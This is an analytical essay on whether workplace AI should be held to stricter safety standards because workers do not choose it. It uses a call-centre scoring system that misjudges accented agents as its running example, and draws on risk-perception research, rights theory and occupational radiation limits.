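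If the researcher in such an experiment lets agents choose whether to use the software, those who pick it will be the ones who already trusted it, and they may demand less safety for that reason rather than because they had a choice. Randomly assigning agents to read one of two written descriptions avoids this problem, but their answers are then about an imagined situation. The descriptions also have to give both groups the same control and the same information. A respondent who reads only that her software is compulsory may assume that she also can't appeal against a score, and the premium would then partly reflect the lack of an appeal.

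Comparisons of real hazards have the same problem. A survey might find that people would pay more to make train travel safer than to make driving safer, even if a train passenger and a car driver faced an equal chance of death. But the driver has control over the vehicle and the passenger doesn't, while both may have chosen their journeys freely or had no other way to get to work. The extra amount people would pay would therefore be better evidence of how much they value control than of how much they value choice.

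The correlations in the 1978 and 2013 surveys can also mislead because they compare activities using the mean answer for each, which Fox-Glassman and Weber warn hides differences between people. Every participant could object to involuntary exposure and still, for other reasons, want skiing to be safer than pesticides. An experiment that varies only whether exposure is voluntary would detect that objection, but their survey could not.

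### Self-driving cars and AI in court

Research on AI adds evidence about technologies that really are being imposed on some people and chosen by others. The largest share of it concerns cars. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) summarises several earlier experiments and surveys, including 2020 work by Liu and colleagues in which people wanted automated cars to be substantially safer than human drivers before they would accept them.

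A person who buys a self-driving car has chosen it, so this is hard to read as a milder form of the thousandfold effect. Overconfidence is another possible explanation. The same article cites a 2019 study by Nees in which most respondents rated their own driving as above average. A man who believes he has half as many crashes as the average driver would consider a car that has 30% fewer crashes than average less safe than his own driving, and would reject it even if the choice were entirely his. He also gives up control when the car drives itself, and control is the property most closely tied to choice in the older surveys.

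According to the same summary, Hulse and colleagues found in 2018 that pedestrians and cyclists viewed self-driving cars more favourably than regular drivers did. If involuntary exposure made people stricter, one would expect the opposite, because pedestrians and cyclists have less choice about what kind of car they encounter and are hurt worst in a collision. A likely reason for the finding is that human drivers already expose them to risk without their consent, so they can compare one imposed risk with another that may be smaller. The call-centre agents are in a similar position, because they didn't choose the supervisor who listened to five of their calls a month either.

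A survey about legal disputes comes closer to comparing chosen and imposed AI. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 488 people in Germany in June 2025, with quotas for age, gender and education. Respondents read a story about a landlord and a tenant who both consult AI about their rights. The two fail to agree and go to court, where another AI system proposes a settlement without a human judge. The researchers then asked whether the benefits of AI outweigh the risks, once for the consultation and once for the mediation in court.

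Someone who asks a chatbot about tenancy law has chosen to do so, while a tenant whose case goes to an AI mediator may have had no choice. The EU's AI Act also puts mediation, but not consultation, in its high-risk category. But respondents rated the two almost equally, with average scores of 3.29 for consultation and 3.28 for mediation on a scale from 1 to 5, where higher scores mean that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. With 488 respondents, even a gap of 0.15 would probably have been detectable.

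This is weak evidence against an effect of involuntariness, because Kieslich and colleagues did not design the survey to test for one. Respondents expected consultation to help mainly with procedures and documents, and mediation mainly to save time, so a bigger expected benefit from one use could have offset a greater dislike of having no choice. The story also leaves unclear whether either party could have insisted on a judge. And respondents were weighing the benefits and risks of AI in general, not saying how many mistakes they would accept in their own case.

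People who thought AI gives fair and trustworthy recommendations were more likely to think that the benefits outweighed the risks, for both uses. How much respondents knew about AI, and how often they used it, made no significant difference. All the predictors together explained only about 11% of the variation in their answers.

Few of the written comments that Kieslich and colleagues quote are about consent. Errors were the most common worry for both uses, and many people missed the human element, such as a judge's empathy or experience. One respondent did put the objection in terms of choice: "Instead of self-determination, we are moving towards external determination." Others would accept AI if a lawyer or judge checked its work. The researchers concluded that AI services should, for now, run alongside existing ones, which would at least leave people a choice.

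### Compulsory AI at work

The workplace studies closest to this question measure something else. *When Less Is More* (2026) follows a company that opened an AI assistant to its staff on 1 March 2025. Few used it. From 31 March, the company required 200 queries, and the number of employees who had tried the assistant rose sharply. The same people therefore went from voluntary to compulsory use within a month, which is almost the comparison needed to study involuntary risk.

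But the study measured how much employees used the assistant, not how much risk they would tolerate. A company can make people type 200 queries without making them more willing to accept the assistant's mistakes, and the researchers ask whether staff were working with the tool or just generating activity to meet the target. To test whether compulsion made employees stricter, the company could have asked them, before and after 31 March, how many wrong answers in 100 they would accept. It would also have needed a second group whose use stayed voluntary, because a month of experience with the assistant could have changed employees' minds.

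*Would I regret being different?* (2025) describes an experiment that avoids this problem with written scenarios. Participants imagine being new at a consulting firm, where they can take a question to an AI tool or a senior analyst. The researchers vary which of the two is the usual practice, whether the newcomer learns this from colleagues or a manager, and whether she follows it. Such social pressure can make a choice less free, but she can always ask the analyst.

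A small change to the scenario would remove that option. Half the participants could read that the firm requires the AI tool, and the other half that the newcomer chose it herself. Both groups would read that the tool gets one answer in 50 wrong and that she can check its work. They would then say what error rate they would accept.

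## Should safety policy follow people's greater aversion to imposed risk?

If a good experiment showed that call-centre agents want compulsory software to make fewer mistakes than software they have chosen, a regulator would still have to decide whether to write that preference into a rule. Some of what people want from safety policy rests on factual mistakes.

The decision in the call-centre example is harder if the scoring software reduces the total harm but raises the risk for one group. Suppose the agents chose neither the software nor the old five-call review, and the same bonus was at stake under both. The old review wrongly denied 20 of the 400 agents a bonus each year because supervisors happened to hear their worst calls, and every agent ran the same 5% risk. The software cuts the total to 12, but the risk rises to 20% for the 40 agents with a strong regional accent and falls to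 about 1% for the other 360.

Some writers want policy to respect the public's dislike of imposed risk. Others would ignore it and prevent as much harm as the money allows. A third group thinks "involuntary" is shorthand for more specific problems. Some philosophers also hold that imposing a risk can wrong a person even when it makes people safer overall.

### Respecting public judgement

*The Laws of Fear* (Sunstein, 2001) describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compared the public's ranking of environmental dangers with that of its own experts in the late 1980s. The public's top health concerns included radioactive waste and hazardous waste sites, neither of which the experts rated as a high concern. Indoor radon came near the bottom of the public's list, but the experts rated it high. The EPA noticed with some worry that its own spending followed the public's ranking.

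Paul Slovic, one of the psychologists behind the 1978 survey, thinks the public has a point in disputes like this, because a count of deaths leaves out consent and fairness. Suppose two factories each kill one neighbour a year, but only one of them warned the neighbours and paid them. The death counts are equal, but most people would not consider the factories equal. Slovic calls the public's way of thinking a "rival rationality" that experts should respect. His early research focused on people's mistakes, such as overestimating deaths from tornadoes and underestimating deaths from strokes, and he later reflected on how harshly he had judged people in that work.

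Sunstein doubts that Slovic's surveys show a richer way of thinking. The researchers gave respondents scales for voluntariness and fairness, so respondents did not raise those concerns themselves. Someone who believes pesticides kill thousands of people may rate them badly on every scale for that reason alone. In one of Slovic's lists of 90 hazards, people ranked smoking ninth and marijuana 85th. Voluntariness can't explain that gap, since people choose both. Respondents may have thought smoking kills far more people.

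Sunstein also draws on Howard Margolis, who argues that people often notice a hazard without noticing what they would lose by removing it. Parents in New York demanded that schools remove asbestos, although experts considered the risk small. When the work closed the schools for weeks, the parents changed their minds. Some agents might likewise accept the scoring software once they learned that the supervisor's sample had cost more people a bonus, but the 40 agents with strong accents would have no reason to.

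But the case for trusting experts is weaker in a call centre than in toxicology. The people who know most about the software are the vendor, who wants to sell it, and the director, who has already bought it. Sunstein himself reports that toxicologists who work for industry are far more optimistic about chemicals than those in government or universities. The philosopher Hansson (2004) adds in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that, for a non-expert, the chance that the experts are wrong may be a large part of the risk. An agent told that the software misjudges 1% of calls has to consider that nobody may have tested it on voices like hers.

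A regulator that wanted to respect the aversion would also need to know how much weight to give it. When the EPA analysed limits on arsenic, it tested the effect of valuing the risk 7% more highly because exposure was involuntary and hard to control. *The Subtle Vices Behind Environmental Values* (Cross, 1997) cites two studies of how people choose between life-saving programmes. Concerns other than the number of lives saved changed people's preferences by at most a factor of about two in one study and 2.5 in the other.

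Suppose the regulator values preventing one wrongful loss of a bonus at £10,000, including the stress and the mark on the agent's record. The 7% adjustment raises this to £10,700, and a factor of 2.5 raises it to £25,000. The manager's review costs £2,500 for each loss it prevents, so it is justified without any adjustment. The second, independent review costs £60,000 per loss prevented, so neither adjustment would justify it. Starr's factor of 1,000 would, because it raises the value to £10 million.

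Giving extra weight to imposed risk doesn't affect the choice between the software and the supervisor, because both are imposed. Multiplying both totals by 2.5 raises the supervisor's from 20 to 50 and the software's from 12 to 30, so the software still does less harm. The extra weight matters when an employer weighs errors against money, or compares a compulsory system with an optional one.

Cross, a professor of business regulation, opposes following public perceptions, partly because doing so can shift risk onto other people. Under pressure to protect wildlife and the general public, farms replaced long-lasting pesticides such as DDT with ones that break down faster but are more acutely toxic, which put farmworkers in greater danger. Similarly, call centre customers who worry about bad insurance advice might want the company to score every call, and scoring errors would harm the agents.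 This is a good argument against listening only to customers, but it is also a reason to ask the agents.

### Preventing the most harm

The economists Richard Zeckhauser and Kip Viscusi want policy to save as many lives as it can with the money available. If £1 million would save either five drivers or two neighbours of a chemical plant, spending it on the neighbours because they didn't choose the plant means three more people die. In a 1997 note on voluntary and involuntary risks, Sunstein also favoured saving the most lives or life-years, whatever the source of the risk. Counting life-years gives more weight to people who have longer left to live.

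The 1997 note also separates two questions: whether the law should bar people from taking a risk, and whether government should reduce it. Choice matters a great deal to the first. A mountaineer who knows the dangers has a strong case against a ban on climbing, but her choice to climb is no reason to deny her a better weather forecast. Similarly, an agent who prefers the software to her supervisor could reasonably object to a ban on it, but she would still want the vendor to fix its mistakes. An employer therefore can't excuse a high error rate just by making the software optional.

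This approach favours the software in the call centre, because 12 wrongful losses are better than 20. It also requires comparing the second review with everything else the company could do for its staff. If the same £60,000 would prevent ten cases of hearing damage from faulty headsets, the company should replace the headsets.

Economists often defend this approach with benefit-cost analysis, which adds up what people would pay for each improvement. Linnerooth-Buyer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, argues that this defence works only if people care about nothing but their odds of survival. She compares two groups of 1,000 people. In one, each person faces a separate 1-in-1,000 risk of death. In the other, there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that everyone dies, and otherwise no one does. The expected number of deaths is one in both groups. Someone who would pay more to avoid the shared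 risk has not miscalculated, and benefit-cost analysis is supposed to treat each person as the best judge of her own welfare. The same reasoning applies to someone who would pay more to avoid an imposed risk.

The amount people would pay also depends on how much money they have. An agent on a low wage might pay £30 a year for more accurate software but demand £300 to accept the worse version. Linnerooth-Buyer notes that economists use both measures. Choosing the £30 figure assumes the director is entitled to impose the errors unless the agents pay her to stop, while choosing the £300 figure assumes the agents are entitled to accurate scores unless she pays for their agreement.

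Adding up harms also ignores who suffers them. Hansson imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. The only available repairman could stop it, but he would have a 90% chance of dying in an explosion. The factory could instead release the gas, giving each of 10,000 neighbours a 1-in-1,000 chance of death. Sending him in would cause 0.9 expected deaths and releasing the gas would cause 10, so under a rule that minimises expected deaths, the factory should send him in. Hansson thinks a rational decision-maker could refuse because sending him in is unfair to him.

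Ten expected deaths is a lot to accept for the sake of fairness, and many people would refuse. But if the repairman volunteers, most of the objection to sending him disappears, even though the risks are the same. The objection must therefore have been about something other than the size of the risks.

### What "involuntary" may stand for

Sunstein thinks the label "involuntary" hides several different problems. People call the risk from pesticides involuntary, but many shoppers can buy food grown without them. He therefore suggests asking whether people know about a risk and how difficult or expensive it would be for them to avoid it. The 1997 note adds a third question, whether the risk comes with a compensating benefit.

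The note contrasts a well-informed scientist with a low-paid worker. Suppose both signed contracts to handle the same toxic solvent. The scientist has read the studies, could move to another laboratory, and gets a good salary and work she enjoys. The worker has seen only a warning label, has no other offers, and earns little more than he would in a safer job. Calling both risks voluntary because both people signed would ignore what makes his situation worse.

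This approach is useful in practice because each component has its own remedy. The call-centre director could publish the software's error rate for each accent. She could also let agents return to the supervisor's review without penalty, or pay them for the risk. If a wrongful loss costs an agent the equivalent of £10,000, a 3% risk has an expected cost of £300 a year, so a £300 payment would cover the average agent. It would overpay most agents, whose expected cost is about £110, and leave those with strong accents £1,700 short.

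To see whether the three components leave anything out, suppose that agents at two call centres run the same 3% risk. At one, lightning sometimes corrupts the recordings. At the other, the director bought cheap software. All three components match, since the agents at both know the risk, would lose the same amount by leaving and receive the same £300. But only the second group can complain that the director exposed them to the risk to save the company money. Hansson similarly writes that risks don't just exist, but that people take, run or impose them.

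Sunstein could reply that this affects who should pay for a remedy, but not how safe the agents should be. If a surge protector and better software would each prevent the same number of losses for £5,000, the two groups need them equally. This seems right about the size of the risk, but it leaves open what entitled the director to expose an agent to it.

### Wronging someone with a risk

Suppose a man plays Russian roulette on someone who is asleep. The gun doesn't fire, and the sleeper never finds out. The sleeper is unharmed, but it seems obvious that the man wronged him. The philosopher Martin Smith uses this case in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (2024) to introduce the idea that people have a right against the risk of harm as well as against harm itself. In the call centre, the 12 agents who wrongly lose a bonus have a clear grievance. If people have a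 right against risk, the other 388 could have a grievance too.

The grievance of the 12 may not depend on anyone being at fault. In *The Realm of Rights*, Thomson (1990) describes a man who comes home as usual and turns on the hall light. Through coincidences nobody could have predicted, this sends a flash of electricity into the house next door and badly burns his neighbour. Thomson concludes that the man infringed the neighbour's claim not to be harmed, although he did nothing blameworthy. On her view, the director could buy the best software on the market and still infringe the claims of the 12, if their losses count as harms.

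The other 388 raise Robert Nozick's question in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) of how small the probability of a rights-violating harm can be before imposing the risk no longer violates a right. If any probability is enough, ordinary life becomes impossible. Smith points out that a person making toast slightly raises the chance of a fire that kills a neighbour. Driving would violate the rights of everyone near the road. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis, and it is the main difficulty for a right against imposed risk.

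One solution is to set a probability threshold below which the right does not apply. Nozick objected that the tradition of rights he was discussing has no such threshold for the size of a harm, since stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights. A threshold for probability would be odd in that tradition.

Thresholds also give strange results. Smith imagines a threshold of 1 in 500,000 and a man who picks one of 100,000 revolvers at random, only one of which holds a bullet, and fires the gun at a sleeping stranger for fun. If each revolver has six chambers, the risk to the stranger is 1 in 600,000, so the man would violate no right. A threshold can also allow a large total risk. If the limit were 1% a year and every agent faced an independent risk of 0.9%, no agent could complain, but there would be a 97% chance that at least one of the 400 wrongly lost a bonus.

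David McCarthy, whose view Smith discusses, accepts that every imposed risk infringes a right but holds that good enough reasons can make this permissible. Smith replies that this makes rights too easy to override, because a wish for toast would then be enough. Holm, in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016), examines thresholds and a version of the second approach in which every infringement creates a duty to compensate. He finds serious practical problems with both and concludes that the paralysis problem seems fatal to the right.

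Smith proposes separating how probable a harm is from how abnormal it would be. If a toaster burns down the house next door, something has gone badly wrong, but a revolver that fires when the loaded chamber comes up has worked normally. The scoring software is closer to the revolver in this respect, because it hasn't malfunctioned when it marks down a regional accent, although a lost bonus is a much smaller harm.

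### Hansson's condition

Hansson starts with a right against imposed risk and asks which considerations can override it. He first tries a rule that permits any risk outweighed by its benefits. This would let the company expose 40 agents to more errors because 360 others gain. He then tries requiring that the benefits to the person exposed outweigh her risk, but that would prohibit driving, which usually doesn't benefit the other people it puts at risk.

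He loosens this second rule to allow exchanges of risk. Drivers, for example, put each other at risk, and each benefits from being able to drive. People can also exchange different risks. Someone may live near a factory whose product she never uses, while using a product from a factory that pollutes somewhere else. Exposing a person to a risk would then be permissible if it were part of a social system of risk-taking that worked to that person's advantage.

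Hansson rejects this version too, because it would allow an unfair division of dangerous work. He imagines a labour force with a protected upper class and a lower class that does the dangerous jobs. If the lower class is even slightly better off than it would be outside society, the system works to that class's advantage and the rule permits the arrangement. His final condition is therefore that a person's exposure to risk must be part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage", which means she must gain from the system and get a fair share of its benefits.

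In the call centre, the scoring software by itself fails this condition. The risk to the 40 agents with strong accents has risen from 5% to 20%, while the main benefits go to the company and their colleagues. The manager's review, which cuts the 12 losses to 4, could fix this. If the remaining errors fell evenly, every agent would run a 1% risk, lower than under the old system. If all four fell on the 40, their risk would be 10%, still twice what it used to be. Only error rates for each group would show which had happened.

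The weak point in Hansson's condition is the word "system". If the system is the software, the 40 agents lose from it. If it is their whole employment, they may still gain, because a job with a 20% chance of losing a bonus can be much better than no job. If it is the whole economy, they also benefit as customers of other companies that monitor their staff. A company could defend almost any risk by defining the system broadly enough. Hansson calls his condition preliminary and says it needs more detail. For workplace AI, the most useful definition is probably the decision to adopt the software, since the director controls that decision and has to justify it.

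Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, also looks for a middle way, with principles that consider the rights of both those who impose risks and those exposed to them. These principles help explain why a ban on toasters would be wrong, since people are entitled to run their own kitchens. A director's freedom to manage 400 other people's pay is less personal and seems easier to restrict.

### Where the four answers disagree

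| Answer | Does imposing a risk, in itself, call for more protection? | Can the gain to 360 agents justify the loss to 40? |
|---|---|---|
| Respect public judgement | Yes, if the public thinks so | Only if the public accepts the unequal distribution |
| Prevent the most harm | No | Yes |
| Count the components | No, but ignorance, costly avoidance and a lack of compensation do | More easily if the 40 get something in return |
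| Protect rights (Hansson's version) | It calls for a justification to each person exposed | No, unless the 40 also gain and get a fair share |

Slovic and Sunstein disagree mainly about whether the public's aversion reflects values or factual errors. A researcher could narrow that dispute by telling agents the error rates of both the software and the supervisor, then asking whether they still object. Sunstein accepts that policy should incorporate values that survive reflection, so he too would give weight to objections that remained.

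Surveys cannot settle whether a gain to some agents can make up for a loss to others. Two people could agree on every error rate and still reach opposite decisions about the software if one wants to prevent the most harm and the other accepts Hansson's condition. To justify the software to the first, the director only has to show that 12 is less than 20, whereas the second would require her to be able to give an agent whose risk has risen from 5% to 20% a reason for accepting it that takes account of the agent's own interests.

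## Why do safety rules often allow workers more risk than the public?

Many safety regulators treat work as a partly voluntary risk and allow workers more danger than the public. A nuclear power station, for example, may expose its staff to twenty times as much radiation as its neighbours. This is the strongest precedent against holding workplace AI to a stricter standard on the grounds that workers didn't choose it. But regulators justify the looser limits with things like pay, training and monitoring, and an employer who adds AI to an existing job may provide none of them.

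### Where the limits are

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), divides risks of death into three bands. The upper boundary is a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers, and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public when an activity imposes the risk on them for the general good. HSE would normally rule out an activity whose risk exceeds these limits, whatever its benefits. The lower boundary is 1 in a million for everyone, and below it HSE usually asks for little more. Risks in between are "tolerable", meaning people will live with them for a benefit as long as somebody keeps them under control.

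The workers' figure comes from HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992). HSE looked at the most dangerous ordinary jobs, such as coal-face work, roofing and offshore oil, and judged that a risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 a year was the most that any large group of workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and a few small groups, such as divers and helicopter pilots, faced more. HSE then argued that the public's limit should be at least ten times lower, and noted that the result happened to equal the average risk of dying in a traffic accident.

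This is Starr's method again, with the same weakness. Accident records show how much risk roofers take, but a roofer with no other job offer may never have found that risk acceptable. The factor of ten is also a judgement, because HSE didn't measure how much more risk people accept at work.

The gap is wider for radiation. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) is an independent expert body whose advice many countries follow. It sets limits in millisieverts (mSv), a unit of dose that reflects likely harm to the body. Natural sources give a typical person about 2 mSv a year. According to ICRPaedia's *Dose limits*, workers may receive 20 mSv a year on top of that, averaged over five years, with no more than 50 mSv in any one year. The public limit is 1 mSv a year.

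British law has used the same two figures since 2000, when they replaced limits of 50 mSv for workers and 5 mSv for the public, according to a minister's statement in Hansard (2002). The change lowered both limits but doubled the ratio between them from 10 to 20. The United States adopted the lower public limit and kept 50 mSv for workers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had chosen that figure so that a radiation worker's risk of fatal cancer would roughly equal the risk of death in other industries.

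Some of ICRP's exceptions match whether people chose the risk more closely than its general limits do. Informed volunteers on urgent rescue missions may exceed the normal dose limit. An embryo can't volunteer, and once a worker declares a pregnancy, ICRP limits the embryo's further dose to about 1 mSv, the same number as for the public. But embryos are also more vulnerable to radiation, so consent may not be the reason for the lower limit.

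The best-known American figure comes from a case about benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) wanted to cut the permitted level in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the new limit because OSHA had not shown that workers faced a "significant" risk under the old one. The lead opinion said that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly wouldn't be significant. But if regularly breathing petrol vapour containing benzene had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal, a reasonable person might well want to reduce the risk. The opinion added that the test was "not a mathematical straitjacket" and left OSHA to decide what level of risk was significant.

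### One in a thousand of what?

These figures are hard to compare because some are yearly risks, some are doses, and the Court's has no stated period. One way to compare them is to assume that a career lasts 45 years, that the risk is the same every year, and that the Court's example covers a whole career. For radiation, HSE estimated in 1992 that each millisievert adds 5 in 100,000 to a person's chance of dying of cancer, and assumed that the risk stays proportional to the dose even at small doses.

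A worker who receives 20 mSv in a year therefore adds 20 × 5 in 100,000, or 1 in 1,000, to her chance of a fatal cancer. Over 45 years, that comes to 45 in 1,000, or 4.5%. (Adding up the years slightly overstates the largest risks, because nobody can die twice.)

| Level | Risk of death for each year | Over 45 years |
|---|---|---|
| US radiation limit for workers (50 mSv) | 1 in 400 | 11% |
| ICRP radiation limit for workers (20 mSv) | 1 in 1,000 | 4.5% |
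| British tolerability limit for workers | 1 in 1,000 | 4.5% |
| British tolerability limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 | 0.45% |
| ICRP radiation limit for the public (1 mSv) | 1 in 20,000 | 0.23% |
| Supreme Court's benzene example | 1 in 45,000 | 0.1% |
| British "broadly acceptable" level | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0045% |

The Court's one-in-a-thousand risk is 45 times smaller than HSE's, though the figures look identical. Applied to radiation, it would correspond to about 0.44 mSv a year, less than half of what ICRP allows for the public. HSE's figure is also the most risk the regulator will tolerate for workers, while the Court's is a risk large enough for a regulator to start acting on.

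The same arithmetic suggests that the benzene case was a close one. An industry witness had testified that the old limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. That is at most 1 in 90,000 a year, or 1 in 2,000 over a career, which is half the Court's own example of a risk worth reducing. OSHA lost largely because it had refused to estimate the risk. It argued that no level of exposure to a carcinogen was known to be safe and that industry should have to prove otherwise, but the lead opinion put the burden of proof back on the agency.

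The table also slightly overstates the gap between workers and the public. A neighbour of a chemical plant may live there for 80 years rather than 45, and at the British limit her lifetime risk would be 0.8%. The worker's 4.5% is between five and six times that risk, rather than ten times.

### Reasons for the gap

An article from the Health Physics Society, an association of radiation safety specialists, raises the question of why workers and the public should have different radiation limits if they have the same physiology.

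HSE's main answer was that workers know about the risk and "have some choices in the matter", while the public can't choose whether to be exposed. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, explain that regulators also presume workers will accept more risk than people who gain little or nothing from it, because work gives them an income. In support, the Academies cite studies showing that pay rises with danger, including Starr's 1969 article. Otway and Cohen found his evidence on wages weak, and economists still argue about how much wages compensate workers for risk.

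Training and monitoring are supposed to make the extra exposure safer. US nuclear operators must train workers who may receive more than 1 mSv a year, which is also the public limit, the American Institute of Physics reported in 2026. Radiation workers in Britain wear dosemeters, and their employers must keep records that the workers can inspect. The US Supreme Court described monitoring and medical tests as a "backstop", because OSHA could learn from them whether it had set a limit too high, and employers could move unusually sensitive workers before they suffered permanent damage.

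The public also includes children and people who are already ill. Public exposure doesn't stop at the end of a shift, and many people face other risks in their own jobs.

Finally, it can cost much more to protect people who work next to a hazard than people who live a mile away. Someone has to inspect and repair a reactor's pipes. Suppose a year of this work gives one worker 20 mSv. Under the public's limit of 1 mSv, the operator would have to divide the work among 20 people. If risk is proportional to dose, the expected number of cancers is the same whether one person receives 20 mSv or 20 people receive 1 mSv each. The lower limit would spread the risk more fairly without reducing the total, unless it also led the operator to install better shielding or use a robot.

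Several of these reasons have nothing to do with consent. Children's sensitivity, for example, would justify a lower public limit even if every adult had agreed to live near the plant. The ratios of 10 and 20 therefore don't show how much extra risk a worker's choice is supposed to justify, for much the same reason that Starr's graph couldn't isolate the effect of voluntariness.

### The double standard

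The philosopher Shrader-Frechette (1988), in *Public and Occupational Risk*, called this gap a double standard, and she has criticised it ever since. One of her objections is that workers rarely have the information they need to give informed consent. Shrader-Frechette (2007), in the *American Journal of Public Health*, calculated that US limits allow enough radiation to cause one extra cancer death per 400 workers a year, the same figure as in the table. She pointed out that the limits apply separately to each source or type of exposure, such as work or medical scans, so workers typically don't know their total dose or how it affects their risk.

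A defender of the gap could reply that this calls for better records rather than equal limits. An employer could give every worker a running total and explain what it means. That seems right, but the looser limit then depends on the records, and the argument from consent fails if the employer doesn't provide them.

Her objection about poverty is harder to answer. In the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Ethical problems in radiation protection* (2001), she and Lars Persson argue that people become less willing to take risky jobs as their education and income rise, so those jobs often go to people with the fewest alternatives. Their example is uranium mining in the United States, where most miners were Native Americans from communities with high unemployment. Even with perfect information and generous pay, a miner whose only alternatives are unemployment or leaving home hasn't made a fully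 voluntary choice.

The usual reply is that the miner could lose his job under a stricter limit, which would leave him with even fewer options. This is a serious concern if the mine can't afford to reduce the risk. But if it can afford ventilation that would meet the limit, the miner can keep his job and breathe safer air, and his lack of alternatives is a reason to require the mine to install it.

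Opponents of the double standard also argue that radiation can harm workers' future children, who don't receive the wages and didn't choose the risk. The evidence for this is weaker. HSE reported in 1992 that studies of people exposed to radiation, including survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan, had found no increase in hereditary defects. Animal experiments suggested that the risk of serious defects was well below the risk of fatal cancer to the person exposed.

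### The duty to do better than the limit

British safety law requires employers to reduce any risk "so far as reasonably practicable", even when it is already below the looser limit for workers. Employers decide which precautions this requires by comparing the cost of each with the harm it would prevent. HSE notes that regulators can favour safety in this comparison by requiring a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

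Suppose this duty covered lost bonuses, and preventing one wrongful loss was again worth £10,000. The call-centre company would have to pay for the manager's review and for a measure that cost £12,000 per loss prevented, even though an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject that measure. The second, independent review costs six times the benefit, so the company could reasonably argue that its cost is grossly disproportionate. The duty would still apply if all 400 agents signed a form accepting the errors, because it doesn't depend on their agreement.

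Under American law on toxic substances, OSHA must find a significant risk before it can require employers to reduce that risk as far as is feasible. It cannot set a limit on a risk that is not significant, even if workers would welcome one.

The British duty probably protects workers more than the British limit, which HSE says "rarely" makes a difference. In 1999/2000 the yearly risk of death was about 1 in 13,000 in farming, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing), 1 in 15,000 in mining and 1 in 21,000 in construction. So the average worker in Britain's most dangerous industries already faced less risk than the limit for the *public* allowed. But these averages include people in site offices as well as people on roofs, and some groups certainly faced much higher risks. HSE had rejected a public inquiry's proposal to limit the average risk to nuclear workers, because an average depends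 on which workers are included.

In the United States, this duty is now in dispute. Nuclear operators have to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", but in July 2026 the NRC proposed dropping that requirement while leaving the dose limits unchanged. The NRC objects that nobody knows when an operator has done enough. Operators vary widely in how much they spend to avoid a given dose, and they generally spend far more than the NRC's benchmark. Idaho National Laboratory's *Reevaluation of Radiation Protection Standards* (2025) goes further, recommending that all such duties be removed below 50 mSv and that a limit of 100 mSv be considered later, because the evidence of harm from low doses is so uncertain.

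The uncertainty is real, but the NRC's position is awkward because its proposal keeps the model in which every dose carries some risk, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC holds public meeting for proposed rule eliminating ALARA*. Under that model, a worker exposed at the limit would still face the 1 in 400 risk in the table, but her employer would no longer have a general duty to lower it. The NRC expects the whole package to save the industry about $9.5 million a year, which is modest for a national industry. Its complaint that the duty is vague is a stronger argument, and it would also apply to software. An employer told to make call scoring as accurate as is "reasonably practicable" would want to know how many calls to test and when to stop.

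### Adding AI to an existing job

A new nuclear worker knows that the plant contains radiation, but most of the 400 agents took the job before the scoring software existed, so they couldn't have weighed its errors against the salary.

The company didn't raise anyone's pay either. The agents had the same jobs and salaries the month before, so the director could count these as benefits of the software only by showing that the call centre would have closed without it. The 360 agents without strong accents do benefit, because they wrongly lose a bonus less often than under the old review, but nothing compensates the other 40 for their extra risk.

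Training can justify more exposure if it gives workers some control. A maintenance worker can learn to plan a repair so that she spends less time near a radioactive pipe. Learning what the software counts as courtesy might help the agents, but no reasonable employer would train them to lose their accents.

The software records every word the agents speak, but nobody records how often it is wrong about them. The equivalent of a radiation worker's dosemeter would be for a manager to rescore a random sample of each agent's calls, without seeing the software's score, and show the agent the results. A workforce of healthy adults excludes children, who are more sensitive to radiation, but it includes the people most sensitive to this software's errors, who are agents with strong accents.

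Cost is less clear. A vendor can fix a fault for every agent at once, which is much cheaper than shielding each worker separately. But a fault that affects a rare accent may be expensive to find and correct.

Regulators don't check whether these reasons apply to each job. HSE's limit of 1 in 1,000 also covers a factory worker whose employer introduces a new solvent ten years after hiring her, even if she gets no pay rise. This is a good objection to the idea that any new hazard calls for the public's limit. But introducing the solvent also creates duties for the employer. Under British rules on hazardous substances, the employer must first try to avoid or replace it, then contain it with measures such as ventilation, and only then rely on protective equipment. OSHA had a similar preference in the benzene case because it believed that workers rarely use respirators properly.

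Like a respirator, an appeal against a bad score protects only the people who use it properly. Following the same order, the company would first ask whether scores need to affect pay at all, then correct the software and check its rankings, and leave appeals for the errors that remain.

Other workplace AI fits the precedent better. A picker who joins a warehouse that already has robots can see them at the interview. If the company trains her, gives her a stop button and logs every near miss, most of the usual reasons for allowing workers more risk apply to her. They apply less well to a colleague who took the job before the robots arrived, even though both work in the same aisles.

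### Risks other than death

HSE's numerical limits cover only the risk of death, and the radiation limits in the table mainly concern cancer. HSE's limits could apply directly to a warehouse robot that might crush someone, but not to an AI error that costs a worker a bonus. A limit of 1 in 1,000 a year would allow the call centre one wrongful loss every two and a half years among its 400 agents. That is far stricter than its current 3%, even though losing a bonus is much less serious than death.

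Even when the risk is death, HSE considers more than the numbers. In the late 1990s, the average risk to the public from gas in Britain was about 1 in 1.5 million a year, lower than the level HSE calls broadly acceptable. But some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks on gas heating to save money, which put their tenants, who were often young, at greater risk. HSE took firm enforcement action and publicised the need for annual checks. If the call-centre director saves money by not testing the software on regional accents, the 40 agents have much the same complaint as the tenants, however low the average error rate is.

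## Does taking or keeping a job amount to consent to the employer's AI?

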